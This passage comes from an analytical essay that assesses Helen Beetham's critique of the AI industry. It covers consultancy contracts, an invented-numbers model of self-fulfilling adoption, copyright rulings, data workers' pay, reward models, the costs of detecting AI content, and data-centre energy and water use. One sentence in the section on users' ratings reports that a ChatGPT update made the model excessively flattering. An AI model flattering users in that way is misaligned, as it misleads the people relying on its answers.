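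Beetham's main British example is Faculty, a consultancy. Jolly (2025), in *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech*, reported that Faculty resells other companies' models, notably OpenAI's, and advises on their use, but doesn't build its own. It has worked for the health service and on education and AI safety, and a defence partner said it had experience of putting AI models on drones. Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI* puts its government contracts at at least £26.6 million. Beetham adds that a Faculty employee spent a year working on AI policy in a minister's office, and that the newly retired head of the Royal Air Force joined the firm. Faculty's van der Lem was unfazed by the press coverage and told Sifted that many people had "treated it as an advert".

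Faculty is better evidence of access to government than of large earnings from it. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* reports that the government plans to spend over £5 billion on military AI systems. That is about 200 times the value of those contracts, but under 2% of the £298 billion four-year defence budget. Faculty's later sale does fit Beetham's account of buy-outs. In January 2026 the consultancy Accenture agreed to buy the company, which had about 400 staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026).

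She was also right about Palantir, an American data company that built its business on military and intelligence work. In early November 2023 she warned that it was the leading contender to run a new data platform for the National Health Service. It won the contract, worth up to £330 million, later that month. But in the same post she complained that school funding was going to the "shareholders" of Oak National Academy, which produces lesson materials. Oak is a public body that publishes its lessons under an open licence, so it is closer to what Beetham recommends than to what she fears.

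### The bet on adoption

Beetham argues that investors in AI have made a bet that pays off only if everyone else reorganises around the product. When the people who run universities and other institutions tell their staff that AI is unavoidable, she writes, they are "actively producing a future" in which the bet pays off. They may sincerely believe that they are only describing what is coming.

A simple game with invented numbers shows when this can happen. Suppose 101 firms each decide whether to buy an AI system that costs £10,000 a year and does £4,000 worth of useful work. A firm that buys the system loses £6,000. A firm that doesn't buy it loses £100 for every other firm that does, because clients come to expect faster work and developers of new software assume that everyone has AI.

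| Other firms buying | Result of staying out | Result of buying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 | −£6,000 |
| 40 | −£4,000 | −£6,000 |
| 60 | −£6,000 | −£6,000 |
| 100 | −£10,000 | −£6,000 |

A firm does best to stay out if nobody else buys and to buy if everybody else does, with the tipping point at 60 other buyers. Both outcomes are stable, because no firm gains by changing its decision alone. A manager who expects wide adoption should therefore buy, and if enough managers expect it, it will happen. Every firm then ends up £6,000 worse off than if nobody had bought, while the supplier collects just over £1 million a year.

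The argument depends on the product being mediocre. If the system does £12,000 worth of work, buying it gains £2,000 whatever the others do. Narrow adoption is then no longer stable, and a leader who calls adoption inevitable is making a correct forecast. The argument also fails if the product is bad enough. At a price of £15,000 for the original £4,000 of work, buying loses £11,000, which is more than staying out can cost, so no prediction about the future will persuade anyone to buy. The prediction can be self-fulfilling only if the price exceeds the value of the work by less than £10,000.

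A programmer who can test the output automatically may well be in the £12,000 case, while a university that buys because its competitors have bought is probably in the £4,000 case. Beetham writes as though almost everyone were in the £4,000 case. That was more plausible for the models she was criticising than for those on sale in late 2026.

The game also shows why a supplier might sell at a loss. At an introductory price of £3,000, each firm gains by buying the system even if no other firm does, so they all buy it. The supplier can then charge £13,000 and keep its customers, because each firm loses £9,000 by paying but would lose £10,000 by giving up AI. The firms can still switch if a rival sells an equivalent system for £3,000, unless moving their files and retraining their staff costs more than they would save. These switching costs are why Beetham worries about arrangements such as the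 British government's five-year agreement with Microsoft.

Savers now have a stake in AI too. According to AI Now Institute's *Is the AI Bubble Too Big to Fail*, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Broadcom accounted for 60% of a year's returns on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Amba Kak, who co-directs the institute, concludes that "all roads lead to big tech". Savers' stake gives governments a reason to protect investment in AI even if the product disappoints.

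### Why the argument doesn't need Bayes

Beetham supports her economic argument with the same account of Bayesian probability that she uses to explain the models' errors. She says that Bayesian probability values a prediction against alternative bets, and that training is "adversarial" because it sets different states of a model betting against each other. The first claim has some basis. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who founded the modern Bayesian view in the 1920s and 1930s, measured belief by the odds a person would accept. Someone who is 70% sure of rain should pay up to 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains. But the ticket pays out only if it rains, so the result of the bet still depends on whether the prediction is true.

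The second half misdescribes how developers train language models. In the main stage, a program gives the model existing text and checks what probability it assigned to the actual next word. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 1.61 for a probability of 0.2 and 0.69 for 0.5. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of words. This stage involves no opponent, whereas "adversarial" properly describes a method from 2014, used mostly for images, in which one network makes fakes and another is trained to detect them. Later stages are a little closer to her description, because developers compare several answers and reward the better ones.

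The analogy between investors' predictions and a language model's hides what is distinctive about Beetham's economic argument, which is that investors can make their predictions come true by persuading people to buy. A model can't do this, because the next word is already on the page. The adoption game would work just as well for fax machines, since an institution may buy something because it expects others to, and explaining that doesn't require a theory of probability.

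### Repurpose, rebuild and refuse

If adoption depends on expectations, organisations can change it by acting together. Suppose 41 of the 101 firms publicly commit to staying out. Each of the other 60 then faces at most 59 other buyers, so staying out costs it no more than £5,900, and buying is the worse choice. Beetham doesn't make this argument, but it is a good reason to insist on solidarity, as she does. Without solidarity, she expects governments and educational organisations to be "picked off one by one".

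Beetham groups possible responses under "repurpose, rebuild and refuse". Repurposing means building small public or community models, teaching people where AI fails, and funding research that the industry doesn't control. Rebuilding means protecting culture from synthetic media. Librarians would keep AI crawlers out of their collections, archivists would hold copies offline, and teachers would make room for live, unrecorded work. Refusing means rejecting partnerships with AI companies, investments in them, and any reorganisation that leaves staff overworked or less skilled. A trade union could negotiate over that last demand. But Beetham would also refuse any system that "may be harmful", which probably rules out nearly all of them.

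She wants governments to provide public computing infrastructure, and the people most affected to help decide who gets to use it. In *Code Dependency*, Shearer and Davies (2025) make a similar case, warning that Labour's AI policy could strengthen the monopolies. Beetham's own model is Europe, and she contrasts Britain with France, which she says is putting €109 billion of public money into compute. Most of that money was private, much of it from the United Arab Emirates and a Canadian investment firm, so her leading example of a public alternative is largely private. Open-weight models make a public alternative more practical than it was in 2023, because a public body can adapt a published model instead of paying to train one. It would still depend on companies, many of them Chinese, continuing to publish their models.

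Beetham's attitude to those companies has hardened. In 2023, she accepted that there might be "no way to avoid some relationship with the big commercial models" and wanted universities to negotiate as a bloc. In the 2025 essay, she questions whether a middle position exists and mocks the academic who steers "between naked power and poor thought". In her keynote that year, she urged educators to stop looking for common ground with the AI project. Her practical advice has changed less than her tone, since repurposing AI still involves using it. A bloc strong enough to refuse is also strong enough to demand better terms, so negotiation looks less like surrender than she suggests.

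Stephen Downes liked Beetham's more conciliatory arguments. He called the answers she gave after her 2023 keynote "pretty reasonable", and was most struck by her chart of universities' withdrawal from building AI. Responding to another post, about intelligence, he wanted more recommendations and less "we don't like these people". That was a fair complaint about some of her writing, but her right-to-education essay contains 21 recommendations, and Downes called it well worth reading. Mark Carrigan was more enthusiastic and described her proposals as "excellent", but he reproduced only her list for repurposing, not her lists for rebuilding and refusing.

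Hagen Blix, co-author of *Why We Fear AI*, criticises the habit of attacking AI hype. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, published in Liberal Currents, argues that exaggeration is a technical failing, while the real problem is who uses AI and for what. Honest advertising would not help when a government uses unreliable software to pick out foreign students whose visas it might cancel, because the software's mistakes frighten even more people into silence. Nor would it stop an employer from holding down wages by threatening to replace staff with a machine that does the job slightly worse but much more cheaply.

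Blix is right that power can outlast hype, and Beetham would surely agree, since wages and surveillance are among her main subjects. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* likewise treats the industry's course as harmful whether or not the technology works well. But hype also shapes what people expect others to do. In the adoption game, all 101 firms might buy a poor product only because each expects the rest to. A critic could stop them all from buying by weakening the hype enough that each firm expects at least 41 others not to buy.

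## Who bears the costs in data, labour and energy?

Beetham sees four groups of people behind a chatbot's answer: authors, engineers, data workers and users. In the ALT keynote, she says that only the engineers are both acknowledged and well rewarded. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

### What authors got

Beetham complained in 2023 that developers scraped writers' work, copying it automatically from the internet, and paid nobody. In June 2025 an American judge, William Alsup, ruled on how Anthropic had obtained the books it used to train Claude. The company had bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. Alsup held that training on books and scanning purchased ones were both fair use, the American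 exception that allows some copying without permission, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works before lawyers' fees.

Anthropic paid for pirating books, not for training on them. If Alsup is right, a developer can buy a used copy of a book, train on it and owe the author nothing. Many writers whose books were pirated won't receive anything either, because the settlement covers only works registered in time with the US Copyright Office.

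Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the 13 authors who sued had offered too little evidence of lost sales. He thought that better-prepared authors would often win, since a model trained on books can flood the market with competing books. That reasoning is much closer to Beetham's. In February 2025 another American court had ruled against Ross Intelligence, which copied Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a rival search tool, though the tool was not generative.

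European courts disagree as well. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that an image model that stores no pictures is not an infringing copy. Getty Images, which brought the London case, had already dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that any of the training took place in Britain. Higher courts can overturn all these rulings, and new claims keep coming. In January 2026 music publishers sued Anthropic for more than $3 billion, partly over pirated downloads.

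Developers have also bought licences, but mostly from publishers. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced in 2024 that Microsoft would pay it an initial $10 million for access to its content, and academics complained that nobody had asked them. This fits Beetham's description in *After Expertise* of companies copying scholarship and selling it back to universities. It is no longer true that nobody has paid, since a few companies have paid some owners, often after a lawsuit, but most writers have received nothing.

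She also accuses wealthy governments of "rolling back copyright laws" to attract AI business. In December 2024, Britain proposed letting companies train AI on any work whose owner had not opted out, but ministers backed away after musicians and writers protested.

### An hour of data work

Beetham says in the keynote that Meta used over a million human annotations to refine Llama 2, a model it released in 2023. Meta reported in its own paper that people chose the better of two answers 1,418,091 times. Beetham's figure for pay, about $1 to $3 an hour, is also well supported. *Time* reported in January 2023 that Kenyans who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. They worked for an outsourcing company, Sama, which charged OpenAI $12.50 an hour. Sama said the fee also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

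The keynote also mentions a lawsuit by Kenyan workers, but the workers who sued had moderated Facebook. Those who had worked on ChatGPT petitioned their parliament, as Beetham correctly says in *Labour in the middle layer*, her 2023 essay on data work. Sama hired people for both jobs. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes one moderator who had taught science to university students.

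Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that moderators could sue Meta in Kenya. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports a claim for about $28 million, in which one worker accuses Meta and Sama's Kenyan company of intimidation and of dismissing people who would not comply. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reports that in November 2026 the two sides were still disputing who is accountable for the moderators' mental health. Workers can also lose their jobs when a contract ends. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama tried to keep the contract and failed.

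The Pulitzer Center reports that an investor in Scale AI, an American supplier of labelled data, defended the low wages in 2019 by saying that labelling in an air-conditioned internet café was a better job than pulling a rickshaw. That may be true, but the comparison ignores what the customer can afford. OpenAI was paying at least six times what the labellers took home. GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, says data work is outsourced to poorer countries partly because of high youth unemployment and weak regulation there, which leave workers with little bargaining power.

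Pay is higher in the United States, but not generous. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces reporting on GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rate answers for Google. General raters started at $16 an hour and "super raters", many of them teachers or people with advanced degrees, at $21. In a survey of American data workers by the CWA union, only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

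### Doctors, lawyers and mathematicians

Beetham bases her claim that data work is moving to professionals on a statement by the investor Marc Andreessen, who said that AI laboratories were hiring thousands of programmers, doctors and lawyers to write out answers by hand. She adds that Meta "acquired" Scale AI because the models depend on human experts.

Meta in fact paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for a non-voting 49% stake in Scale. It also hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Hiring him was probably a large part of the reason for the deal, so the deal is weak evidence for Beetham's point. OpenAI's move away from Scale and the growth of Scale's rivals are better evidence. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had already been winding down its work with Scale and wanted suppliers of more specialised data. Mercor, a rival that recruits professionals to train models, said in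 October 2025 that it was paying more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour.

At $85 an hour, $1.5 million buys about 17,600 hours of work, or 35 minutes a day for each contractor, which is too little for a good living. Workers don't always get the advertised rate. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes mathematicians correcting a model's reasoning on Outlier, a Scale subsidiary, which advertised $50 an hour and paid $25 for reviewing. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, one worker says Outlier suspended their account when it owed them $20 to $30, and never paid. The company did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions about wage theft.

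Yang (2026) interviewed ten workers in China and Australia for *An AI job boom?* and found the widest range of pay. Specialists, usually in rich countries, could earn A$400 to A$800 an hour, but specialist tasks were rare. People doing general labelling often earned A$6 a day or less, which is at most 75 cents an hour for an eight-hour day. Chinese platforms often paid only for work that had passed an assessment, so workers could earn nothing for hours of labour. Ten interviews can't establish an average, but they suggest that a study Beetham cited in 2023, in which education made a negligible difference to what crowd workers earned, is out of date. Education can now make an enormous difference, at least for the few who get the expert tasks.

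### Does the work end?

Downes compared data work with construction in his reply to *Labour in the middle layer*. He accepted Beetham's examples but argued that such labour leads to "almost inevitable" automation, and that machines would gradually take over the construction work too.

For Llama 2, Meta used people's comparisons of answers to train a second model, called a reward model, which can score any number of new answers without further human judgements. If two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points 95%. If each of the 1.4 million comparisons took five minutes, which is only a guess, people spent about 118,000 hours on them. Spread over a billion answers, that is less than half a second of human work per answer.

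The same paper also supports Beetham's point, made in Pondering AI's *The Nature of Learning with Helen Beetham*, that this work is not "one and done". Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches because a reward model trained on answers from an older version of the model became less accurate at judging a newer version's answers. Each improvement to the model therefore required more human judgements.

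Later methods support Downes. In 2022 Anthropic described a technique in which a model, rather than people, judges which answers are harmful, using written principles. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that one of its models had learned to write out long chains of reasoning from automatic rewards alone, mainly for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. This contradicts the 2025 essay's suggestion that such reasoning comes from data workers who write and rate explanations. Data workers contribute to many products, and DeepSeek added written examples to make its released model's output more readable, but the basic ability didn't require their work.

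However, programs can't mark everything. There is no simple test for whether a chatbot has comforted a grieving person well or given sensible advice about a lease. FES, a German political foundation, describes annotators who use ethical and cultural judgement to decide what is acceptable. According to the reporting in Casilli, GlobalLogic's team of super raters grew from 25 in 2023 to almost 2,000. But *Wired* reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 raters, and that internal documents suggested it was using raters' work to train a system that could replace them. All of Yang's interviewees said they were getting less work as AI advanced and that the remaining tasks were harder.

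Downes is right about what happens to a particular task, and Beetham is right that companies have kept finding new ones. Moving from one finished job to the next is also normal in other work, such as building. Either way, the arrangement is poor for the data workers, because doing a task well helps to eliminate it and the next one may require qualifications such as a medical degree. In the CWA's survey, 36% of workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs.

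### The users' share

The fourth group works without pay, and mostly without thinking of it as work. The Social Science Research Council points out that users who give ChatGPT's answers a thumbs-up are doing checks a company would otherwise have to pay for. These ratings can change a model noticeably. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and said that a new training signal based on users' ratings had probably contributed. A few months later, Anthropic began training on ordinary customers' conversations unless they opted out, though business accounts were exempt.

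Beetham's case is stronger when contributors had no choice, since most people would probably accept giving a click in exchange for a free service. She told Pondering AI that a British government project for educational AI was pooling curriculum materials with anonymised data from school pupils. Teachers spent years producing those records for another purpose, and she argues that a useful generated lesson plan owes more to their labour than to statistical methods.

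### Paying to prove that something is real

In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of ethnically diverse Nazi soldiers and American Founding Fathers, and Google stopped it from generating images of people. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for cases where a range made no sense. Beetham points out in *Who pays for 'authenticity'?* that pictures of white Founding Fathers would have been just as fake, only harder to spot, which most of the public argument missed.

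Downes replied that everything depends on what "authentic" means. But Beetham had already given a workable answer: experts "authenticate" historical images by checking them against agreed standards, which was necessary long before AI. One of her examples is an image of the Paris Commune from the 1870s, which a society portrait-maker created by combining several photographs and using some painterly techniques. Generative AI has made plausible fakes almost free to produce, while archivists still need as long as before to establish where a picture came from. The owners of genuine material therefore have to spend more to persuade people that it is genuine.

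Buying a detector doesn't remove that work. A journal might receive 1,000 manuscripts, 100 of them machine-written. If its software catches 90 of those but also flags 2% of the human-written ones, the editors have 108 manuscripts to check, 18 of them wrongly flagged. At half an hour each, that takes 54 hours, and the software has still missed ten machine-written manuscripts. OpenAI's own detector caught only 26% of AI-written text in the company's tests, and OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023.

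Beetham predicts that the AI industry will profit from both generating content and detecting it, while the owners of cultural material bear the costs. Some companies, including Grammarly, sell both an AI writing assistant and an AI detector. But the larger AI companies have mostly given away their tools for marking AI-generated content, so detection doesn't yet look like a major source of their income. Her point about who bears the costs is more convincing. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mainly because of automated scrapers. The foundation was paying to deliver material that companies used to train their models.

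Beetham exaggerates the number of AI images, writing that 150 billion entered public space in the first year of text-to-image generation. The usual estimate, by Everypixel in 2023, was 15 billion, and it included images that people generated but never published.

### Energy and water

Beetham writes that enormous data centres threaten power grids and water tables, put toxic waste in vulnerable communities and multiply the computing industry's carbon footprint. The International Energy Agency estimates that all data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, less than 2% of the world's total, and projects that they will use about 1,000 by 2030. These totals also cover video streaming, email and bank records. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the expected growth, or nearly 390 terawatt-hours, more than Britain uses in a year.

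A single question to a chatbot uses very little electricity. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to Gemini took 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines but not training. Durham University cites an outside estimate of 0.42 watt-hours for a short query to GPT-4o, compared with 0.30 for a Google search. At Google's figure, someone who sends 20 prompts a day uses 1.75 kilowatt-hours a year, while a typical British home uses about 2,700. A billion such people would use 1.75 terawatt-hours a year, about the same as 650,000 of those homes.

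Yet that is still under half of one per cent of the electricity data centres used in 2025. Typed questions can't account for the total or its growth. The rest goes on ordinary computing, training, AI built into search and advertising, and heavier uses such as video and software agents. An agent that calls a model 1,000 times to finish one job would use 240 watt-hours even if each call used only as much as a typical prompt, and many use much more.

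The newsletter Interrupted Thoughts concludes that teachers shouldn't feel guilty about using a chatbot, because it uses a minuscule amount of energy and abstaining wouldn't affect the scale of investment. This fits Beetham's view that individuals can't solve such problems alone. It also makes personal refusal a weak environmental measure, whatever its other merits. Samaras, Strubell and Krishnan (2025), in *AI's Energy Impact Is Still Small*, emphasise how governments and companies handle the growth, and Inglesant (2026), in *The AI surge*, warns that the rush to build is outpacing responsible development.

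Global averages also hide the local effects of data centres. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, though many of them predate ChatGPT. Google puts its water use at 0.26 millilitres per prompt, or about two litres a year for someone who sends 20 a day, excluding water used at power stations. But in 2021 its data centres used more than a quarter of the water supply of The Dalles, a small city in Oregon. Beetham's warnings about grids and water tables are sound for places like these, but much less so for the world as a whole.

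Beetham's word "multiplying" is too strong for the carbon footprint on the International Energy Agency's central forecast. In April 2025 the agency expected annual emissions from data centres' electricity use to rise from about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to 300 million by 2035, an increase of two thirds. Her claim about vulnerable communities has better support, although waste is not the main problem. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines without permits near mostly Black neighbourhoods before the county approved 15 of them in July 2025. Durham University reports that manufacturing accounts for 94.5% of the cancer-related toxicity over the life of one widely used Nvidia chip, and that the harm falls mainly on East and Southeast Asia, where most of the factories are.
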